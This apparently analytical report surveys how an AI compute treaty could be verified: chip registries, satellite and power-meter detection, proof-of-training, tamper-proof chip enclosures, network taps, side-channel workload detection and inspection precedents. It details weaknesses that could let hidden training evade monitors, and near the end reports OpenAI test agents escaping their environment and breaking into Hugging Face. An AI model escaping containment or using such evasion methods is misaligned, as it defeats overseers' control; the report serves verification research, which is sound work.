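Chip tracking works best if all the chips come from the same few companies, but China is building its own chip industry. A registry that starts at TSMC will not include the chips Huawei makes in China. Huawei's chips would also need their own secret keys and location software, and foreign inspectors would have to check that these work as described. The United States also has less leverage, because a threat to withhold Nvidia's chips matters less to a country that can make its own.

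The second supply chain is still much weaker. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. A data centre using Huawei's chips therefore needs more electricity and cooling than an equally capable one using Nvidia's, which should make it easier for inspectors to find.

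For now, a registry without Huawei's chips would miss only a small share of the world's computing power. That share could grow quickly, though, and China would have strong reason to keep those chips out of the registry if the United States alone could read the entries. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, so China would have to open its chip factories to inspection or close them.

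Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a plant is too large and complex. Factories for simpler chips are smaller, so if those chips eventually become good enough for dangerous work, it would help to track the chip-making machines as well as the chips. The MATCH Act, one of the three measures in Congress, would restrict ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales of these machines to China. It might slow the second supply chain, but it also gives China another reason to want a supply chain that foreigners can't inspect or cut off.

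### Seventeen million chips without an address

Even a perfect system for tracking new chips would miss those already sold. Epoch AI has tried to work out from public sources who owns these chips and where they are, and Koopmanschap and Barten use its counts to judge how much could be hidden.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners.

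Working out which buildings the chips are in is much harder. The facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, so the locations of some 17 million were unknown. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites, using building permits, company documents and satellite pictures, so the gap does not mean that anyone is hiding chips. A government with legal powers could ask the big cloud companies where the rest are.

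Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million as well, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that figure as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high, since a million H100s working together could reach 10^27 FLOP, the threshold in the most lenient of the proposed bans, in about a month. The million chips probably belong to many small firms and universities that are not hiding anything, but an inspectorate cannot rely on that.

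Waiting for hidden chips to fail would not solve this either, because nearly 98% of them would still work after five years at the fault rate in the American fleet.

### What satellites and electricity meters can show

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). The chips would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but cooling them takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious.

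A site a tenth of that size uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. About 3% of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States have central chillers, which leaves roughly 180,000 buildings to check. One hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The table lists these sizes with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in the strictest proposed ban. The data centre counts are 2023 estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten quote. The counts are probably too low because they leave out many private and Chinese sites.

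| H100s on site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 289 days |

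Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 MW and may fail below that. The evidence for this threshold is thin. As they acknowledge, it comes from a single analysis, in which a program Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed every site below. But only four sites were below 10 MW, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Missing all four is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as about 50%, and the sample has no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW to show where the method begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may already do better than published research.

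Electricity records are another source of evidence. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre uses nearly the same amount around the clock. A utility would notice a 10 MW customer with this pattern, but could not tell from the pattern alone that it was an AI data centre, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. A 0.1 MW customer would be hard to pick out among millions of others. Inspectors would also need the utility to hand over its records, whereas they could collect satellite images without anyone's permission.

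Imagery and electricity records work better together. Images can show whether a large, steady electricity user is a paper mill rather than a data centre, and electricity records can draw attention to a building that looks like a warehouse. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions must be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country. Most traffic from a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, where outside observers cannot see it.

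All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the data centre. If the owner is, nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

How much this matters depends on the limit. Satellites would have a fairly good chance of finding a site that could break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year, since it would draw about 100 MW. They would probably miss a site large enough to break a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Searching from outside by any method is unlikely to find the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues want to monitor, so their rule depends on bringing the chips into monitored buildings before anyone hides them. As training becomes more efficient, smaller sites will be able to break the more lenient bans, and those sites will be harder to find too.

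### The comparison with Iraq

An inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would repeat the IAEA's failure in Iraq, however carefully it counted chips. Avellar and Grunewald blame that failure partly on safeguards that were applied to each facility separately. The agency afterwards began to assess each state as a whole, using a broad range of information about its capabilities.

A similar file on a country's AI capacity could combine factory deliveries, customs records, electricity use, satellite pictures and whistleblower reports. Its compilers would have an advantage that the agency lacked in Iraq, because so few factories make the leading chips that outsiders can estimate the world total and then work out how many are missing. The agency had no such total for Iraq's secret programme, which could draw on uncounted uranium.

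AI inspectors would have less time to detect a violation than nuclear inspectors do. A state that diverts low-enriched uranium still needs months to make a weapon from it. Chips are ready for use once connected, and a large hidden cluster can finish a forbidden training run within weeks, so a yearly search of satellite pictures could easily come too late. The search has a better chance of finding a site during construction, because a building with its own cooling plant and power supply takes many months to finish.

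## Checking what a declared data centre is computing

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. The developer can declare what it is running, but to confirm the declaration, inspectors would need evidence from the code, data and weights, which the developer has good reason to keep secret.

The most complete proposal in 2023 was Shavit's design for detecting forbidden training runs, which had not been built. Other designs have followed, and in 2026 several researchers measured how well an inspector can recognise training from a chip's electricity use.

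### Fingerprints, samples and repeated training

A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights across many chips, and each chip holds an up-to-date piece throughout the training. That piece is a list of millions or billions of numbers, which hardly anyone could produce without running the same training. Shavit uses it as a fingerprint, in four steps:

1. At random moments the chip's built-in software, its firmware, briefly stops the work and copies the weights in memory to the developer's storage. It also keeps a hash of them, so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has altered the copy.
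2. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners and examine them on site or at a neutral place. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
3. For every hash, the developer supplies a record of the training run behind it: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. At first it hands over only hashes of this record, which tie it to one version without revealing the contents.
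4. On a small set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection, the inspectors choose a few stretches between two saved copies. They repeat the training from the earlier copy and see whether they arrive close to the later one. Then they check the record against the rule, for instance by adding up the operations.

Sampling works well here because a single chip can expose a whole training run. If 1% of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check k of them at random,

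chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99^k

With 299 checks the chance is 95%. But a chip may have taken part without saving a fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average, about 5% of them will have none after a month, and the inspectors will need 314 checks to keep the chance at 95%.

Shavit used a fuller version of this calculation to estimate how many inspectors the world would need. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year from a world stock of ten million. If each inspector can check 1,000 a year, that takes 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate depends heavily on the number of chips and the size of the run to be caught. Epoch AI now counts about 20 million frontier chips, and the strictest proposed ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. If those chips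 were as fast as Shavit assumed, the same calculation would give more than 4.5 million checks a year and over 4,500 inspectors.

Repeating the training is the hardest part. Chips round numbers and add them up in slightly different ways, so two honest repetitions gradually diverge. Inspectors must therefore accept a near match, and a cheat may be able to invent a false record that comes near enough. Shavit adapted a method called proof-of-learning, which other researchers had already fooled. A government would also be a stronger opponent than that method was meant for, because it knows the true record and may be willing to use more computing to produce a false one than the original training took. Among other remedies, Shavit proposes making developers commit to their data and settings before a run starts, when they cannot know which fingerprints the chips will save. Inspectors could also keep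 some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) made progress on the rounding problem in *OVIG*, which describes a system for customers who pay another company to adapt an existing model and want to be sure that the company does the work properly. They set the tolerance by repeating honest training on different kinds of chips and measuring how far the corrections to the weights differ. In tests on ten kinds of chips, with the training settings held fixed, the system rejected less than 0.5% of honest work, and none of the attacks they tried succeeded. Checking randomly chosen stretches added 14.3% to the computing. Developers would probably be reluctant to accept that much, as Shavit thought a 1% overhead would be far easier to live with than 20%. The system also does not keep the data private in a dispute, so a treaty could not use it unchanged.

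Shavit's scheme has another gap. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell whether a chip was training a model. Until someone found one, some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, and inspectors could not vouch for them.

### What inspectors would have to prove

The 2025 study by Baker and colleagues deals with rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into four subgoals. Inspectors have to establish that:

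- the declared models and their outputs really came from the declared computing;
- the declared models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires;
- the known data centres did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Inspectors can test what a developer has declared by repeating parts of a training run. To show that the chips did nothing else, they also have to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors have confirmed work that took 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at the usual 40% of full speed. That is too little to break the strictest proposed ban, but thirty times the level at which the same proposal would start monitoring.

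In a November 2024 report, republished in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart used three verification goals as examples: locating chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and showing that safety test results are authentic. The last goal matters because a developer could give the testers one model and the public another. Secure hardware could confirm that the two models have the same code and weights.

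To verify the ban on large training runs, Scher and Thiergart particularly like a measure that requires no access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the corrections that chips exchange during training. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology.

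But developers are learning to train over slow links. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate work. The measure could still be useful for a few years, but negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

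Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to cover all four subgoals. Three are technical, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence agencies.

| Technical layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps records of its own work for confidential analysis | The most detailed view of what a chip does | Making chips that rival states can trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
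| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Proving from the traffic that the chips did only the declared work |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help to estimate the total computing, while trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing data centres | Spotting code and data designed to fool a partial repetition; predicting how much power honest work should use |

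A cheat would have to defeat every layer, so inspectors could tolerate weaknesses in each. But the technical layers are not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need a set of computers that the two sides trust to analyse the evidence, and a flaw in those computers could undermine both. Baker and colleagues also expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced much further.

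### Security built into the chip

Some of the necessary features are already in chips on sale. Nvidia's H100 holds a secret key that proves its identity, runs only firmware with a valid signature, and can issue a signed statement about the software it is running. Nvidia added these features for "confidential computing", which lets customers rent a chip without the cloud company seeing their data.

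The same technology would need to be more secure under a treaty, because the chip's owner might be a government with its own laboratories and years of physical access. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, an earlier system for isolating programs from a computer's owner, as a warning because researchers have repeatedly broken it. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can sign false records that look genuine.

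The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, between the chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out. It encrypts and signs what leaves, and it can combine its records with those of thousands of other guarantee processors. The owner could then prove that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train without revealing the exact number or anything about the method.

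If anyone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses on it. The design would be open source so that rival governments could look for hidden weaknesses. They would also have to check that the factory followed the design, which Baker and colleagues list among the open research problems.

FlexHEGs could also enforce rules. The guarantee processor might stop a training run at a limit, or require several governments to approve it. It could stop the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months or so. This would make verification much more powerful, but whoever controlled the updates could switch off another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and even then many governments would probably object. An agreement could start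 with flexHEGs that only report.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon flexHEGs could be ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering, and no published answer to how much a processor that handles all of a chip's traffic would slow the chip down. The two-year estimate is therefore plausible for a first device, but not for one that could withstand a determined government.

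Baker and colleagues class flexHEGs as network taps, because the guarantee processor is separate from the AI chip and reads its traffic. A separate device could be added to chips already in use, which matters because chip makers take years to bring out a new design and owners keep using the old chips for years after that.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Taps can also monitor a whole data centre. In July 2025 Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed "digital perimeters", which would create a record of a cluster's traffic that the owner could not change later. In June 2026 Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues described a device for this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.

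The gateway calculates a hash of each piece of data that passes through it and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The developer keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the developer has to send the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the hashes and repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same answers. The inspectors never see the data. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

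The main difficulty is that neither side trusts the other's electronics. The developer fears that the gateway will leak secrets to the inspectors, who fear that the developer will smuggle data past it. The design avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust by using optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that send part of the light in a fibre down a second path. The developer can use a splitter to check that everything sent to the inspectors consists of the correct hashes. To prevent smuggling, the gateway also changes the timing of the data and overwrites spare parts of each message with random numbers that both sides help to generate.

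The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is very little for this field. Storage would cost more. When a chatbot's answer appears piece by piece, each piece carries about 200 bytes of packaging. A data centre that sent a million pieces a second would have to store about 17 terabytes of packaging a day, for as long as the agreement required.

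The gateway would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not stop the training run itself. Inspectors would also still have to guard against hidden cables and radio links. Taps on the connections between chips could monitor the training, but they would have to handle far more data, and researchers still have to show how to use that data to prove that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

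### Measuring the current and the power

Inspectors can use their own instruments and avoid the chip's electronics altogether. A chip training a model repeatedly runs data through it, calculates corrections and updates the weights. During inference, when a chip is only running a finished model, it never does the last two steps. Updating the weights depends mostly on memory rather than arithmetic, so the current dips briefly in a recognisable way.

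Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and handled 25 other kinds of workload, including idling. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time, even on language models it had not been trained on. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference to its accuracy, so cheaper instruments might work as well.

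Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters that Nvidia already builds into its chips. They read nine of these counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the method works on different hardware than a test on one chip would be. But the readings pass through software that the owner controls, so the result assumes secure hardware that stops the owner from falsifying them. The program also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. In a data centre with 1,000 chips running only inference, about 30 would be wrongly flagged in each round of checks.

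A program that learns to recognise training may miss a kind of training that was not in its examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) instead had a program learn the pattern of current during permitted work and raise an alarm whenever the current departed from it, which requires no examples of cheating.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The test-day recordings included training episodes, from five seconds to four minutes long, hidden in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

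These numbers overstate how well the alarm works. In 47 of the 188 episodes the alarm was already on when the training began. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and did inference for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during inference, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of up to six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site, since 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms together, as they should in a large training run, but nobody has tested this.

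The model was also tiny by frontier standards, with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an opponent who studies the monitor and adapts to it. Some disguises lowered the detection rate in the earlier studies, but they generally made training slower or more expensive.

The method also depends on a clean reference, the recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from. If inspectors leave out a permitted activity, they will usually notice because the monitor raises false alarms. When Kimpson's reference contained neither idling nor the reading of prompts, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training and later fail to flag it. Kimpson therefore advises inspectors to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions and regularly test the monitor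 with known training. Using several sessions matters because, with a short reference from one session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, because the monitor reacted as strongly to harmless scientific calculations as to training. An agreement could treat such an alarm as the IAEA treats an anomaly.

### One meter for the whole building

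A meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler than a probe on each of 100,000 chips, which would be expensive and which the owner might refuse. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used a method from sonar that can follow this rhythm even when its speed drifts.

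The method found at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, using five minutes of power readings taken at least twice a second. An inspector who acted separately on each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day would get about three false alarms a day. Other equipment that draws power in a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. The main weakness is that the power data came from a computer model of a data centre, and data from a real one may be messier.

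A meter can also help with the accounts. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits how many operations the chips can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how tight this limit is. But the energy per operation varies a great deal with the format of the numbers, the voltage and even the values of the numbers.

Suppose a month of declared work could use anywhere from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, and the meter reads 100. If the work used only 80, the owner had 20 left for something else, enough for 25% more computing at the same energy per operation. If inspectors repeat part of the declared work on the same chips and find that the full month's work should use between 80 and 82 megawatt-hours, at least 18 of the 100 are unexplained.

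Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100, a predecessor of the H100. They express the result as the most hidden computing that a meter cannot rule out, divided by everything the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. With a meter alone, the worst case was 1.16. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. Inspectors can therefore learn almost nothing about the amount of hidden computing from a perfect power meter alone. When they could also repeat the declared work and the agreement restricted how the owner ran the chips, the figure fell to 0.059.

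Whether 5.9% is small enough depends on the treaty's compute limit. If the figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden part could perform about 6 × 10^18 operations a second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, in two days, but would need more than five years to reach 10^27. A power meter could therefore help enforce a lenient limit at a site of this size, but a strict limit would require other evidence as well.

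### Which methods are ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 methods of governing AI through hardware. A method counts as deployable now if a working prototype or product exists, near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research, requiring research if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and speculative if it has no clear path to a working system. The table gives the ratings relevant to checking what chips are computing. Network taps are not among the 20 methods.

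| Method | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Deployable now |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for a rough picture; near-term for recognising AI work |
| Programs that recognise the type of work | Deployable now if the owner cooperates; near-term if the owner may cheat |
| Limits on cluster size through outside equipment | Near-term |
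| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research |
| Secure hardware that certifies what a chip ran | Requires research |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's scheme | Requires research |
| FlexHEGs | Requires research |
| Network limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

The methods most needed for an international treaty are the least developed. Cloud companies' records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but they do not cover companies or governments that own their data centres. The ratings for power monitoring and recognising types of work predate the experiments of June to November 2026. Those experiments have begun to provide the error rates that Ansari found missing, but they do not justify a higher rating for either method against an owner who cheats.

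Ansari quotes an estimate that verification methods built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. If chip makers started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. An agreement before then would have to depend on separate devices and inspectors, and perhaps on cruder measures.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors who cannot be sure what some chips are doing can have the owner switch them off and then check that they stay off. This is a crude measure that needs no research. A power meter works well for the check, because a chip without electricity cannot train anything. But honest owners lose the use of their chips, and better monitoring would mainly let them keep their chips running.

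## Inspecting sites and companies without exposing their secrets

An inspector has to enter a data centre to fit a meter or check that the chips are off. The owner has good reasons to refuse, because the access needed to confirm a declaration may also reveal enough to copy the work. Competitors would pay a great deal for the code, training data and model weights, and some data centres may also do military work.

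Nuclear inspectors take away swabs and readings, which nobody can turn into a bomb, but an AI inspector could take away a complete model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A training method is even easier to steal, because an engineer who reads it in someone else's code can remember it.

Attackers may also target the inspectors. The evaluator METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March attackers stole a key to public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An inspectorate holding evidence from every large developer would attract more capable attackers, so it should store as little of that evidence as possible.

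### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a useful precedent because it covers private companies. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly visit commercial plants, since equipment that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve agents. The treaty binds states, which pass laws to give inspectors access. If an American owner refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

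Any party can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. That state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The inspectors can soon watch the exits and film vehicles leaving, but they may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing to go inside.

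Inside the site, the state can use managed access, as it can with the IAEA. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, though the inspectors choose which ones. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that shows only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so the team does not learn what else the plant makes. If the state hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it does not violate the treaty.

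No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well one would work between hostile states. The US Congress also weakened the obligation to accept one in 1998, when it let the president refuse on national security grounds, an exemption the treaty does not contain.

The timetable would work badly for AI because 108 hours, or four and a half days, is long enough for an operator to stop a forbidden training run and delete the files. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in that time. Nerve agents leave traces in pipes and soil, but carefully deleted files may leave none, so AI inspectors would need records that instruments had made before the visit.

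### Warheads behind a barrier

Warhead inspectors have a harder version of the same problem. They can confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement also reveals its design. The United States, Russia and the IAEA began working on this in 1996 through the Trilateral Initiative.

An information barrier lets an inspector check a warhead without seeing the measurements. A detector and a small computer sit in a closed box beside the warhead. The computer compares the detector's measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

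Both sides then have to trust the device, known as an information barrier. The owner fears that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show a green light. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007 to see whether a state with nuclear weapons and one without could trust the same device. Joint design helps, but the owner will want to keep any device that has been near a warhead, and the inspector then cannot be sure that nobody has changed it.

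In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that needs no secret measurement. The inspectors already have one warhead they trust to be genuine. The owner loads a set of detectors with the exact opposite of the pattern this warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a matching warhead, every detector ends up with the same count, which reveals nothing about the design.

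An owner with a fake warhead could load the detectors with a pattern that matches it. To catch this, the owner has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the trusted warhead. A false pattern therefore has a 50% chance of exposure in each round, and about a 3% chance of going undetected through five rounds (0.5^5).

Engineers have demonstrated information barriers, but no treaty has used one on warheads.

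### What inspectors could do in a data centre

Nobody has carried out an AI inspection under a treaty, but the older regimes and the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues suggest what one could involve. The host would approve each inspector by name and provide escorts, as states do for the IAEA. Inspectors should not have jobs waiting at a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a set of terms for outside evaluators, already includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

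The team would count chips, compare a sample of serial numbers with the register, trace the cables leaving the building and read the power meters. It could do this without seeing the code, and the host could cover screens and unusual equipment. Before leaving, the team would seal spare chips, point cameras at the doors and install whatever taps or sensors the agreement allows.

Neither side could simply trust a device that the other had supplied. One remedy from warhead verification is to make many copies and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the inspectors bring 20 gateways, five of them rigged to leak data, and the host dismantles ten. The chance that the host misses all five is

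C(15,10) ÷ C(20,10) = 3,003 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 1.6%

If only one gateway is rigged, the chance rises to 50%, and one may be enough to steal something. The calculation also assumes that an engineer who opens the device will recognise the fault, which is doubtful with a modern chip.

Ansari argues that equipment for an AI treaty should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. It should show when someone has opened it, as an IAEA seal does, so that inspectors can investigate. This standard is more realistic when the party tampering could be a government, but it helps only if inspectors check the device before the violation is complete.

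The confidential analysis would take place on what Baker and colleagues call trusted clusters, small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. A cluster might sit in a room in the host country with two locks and two sets of guards. The developer would bring in the code and data, and the computers would repeat part of the declared work. As with the information barrier, only an agreed result, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the room.

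Nobody could rebuild a model from a few thousand yes-or-no answers, because each contains at most one bit of information and a terabyte of weights contains eight trillion bits. But a single answer could confirm that a developer uses a particular training method, which may be the secret a rival most wants. The agreement would therefore have to fix the permitted questions in advance.

If the results did not match, the host would first offer an explanation or other evidence, and the two sides could repeat the analysis on fresh samples. An unresolved case would go to a governing body. A guilty state would probably refuse an inspection rather than be caught, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume that a state that refuses has committed a violation, or make refusal itself a violation. The IAEA's right to report that it was "not able to verify" has a similar effect.

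### Interviews and whistleblowers

Engineers could reveal violations that instruments miss. Training a frontier model takes many of them, and an inspectorate could interview them or give them a safe way to report what they know. Baker and colleagues consider both methods fairly simple, with precedents to follow, and think whistleblower programmes are ready to use now, but they question how effective either method would be.

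How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87% with 200 people

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% with 20 people

The real chances are probably lower, because a government would pick people it trusted and threaten the rest. Iraq shows both the value and the danger of defection. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then handed inspectors a large store of documents it had been hiding. Kamel went home six months later, and the regime had him killed within days.

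Whistleblowers can also leak secrets that have nothing to do with a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore want narrow programmes in which staff report privately to the inspectors, and only about breaches of the agreement. Companies would have to honour these programmes, but some leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, according to the study.

People can also lie in interviews. Inspectors can question staff separately and compare their answers, but a group that has rehearsed may stay consistent. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Even truthful answers may not convince governments. Before the 2003 invasion, many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to UN inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder. Those who said the banned weapons no longer existed were largely right, but the US government did not believe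 them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to an AI inspection today is a voluntary arrangement between developers and outside evaluators. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that these risks depend on the company's own monitoring.

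An accident in the summer of 2026 supported this argument. OpenAI's test agents, which are autonomous AI programs, escaped their enclosed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. August (2026) reports in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew. August, an AI auditor, finds that outsiders generally learn about failures only when the developer chooses to tell them, and wants compulsory audits that include test environments.

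Some outsiders had already seen more than finished models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. In September Dario Amodei promised a permanent team of evaluators inside Anthropic and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises to slow development. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

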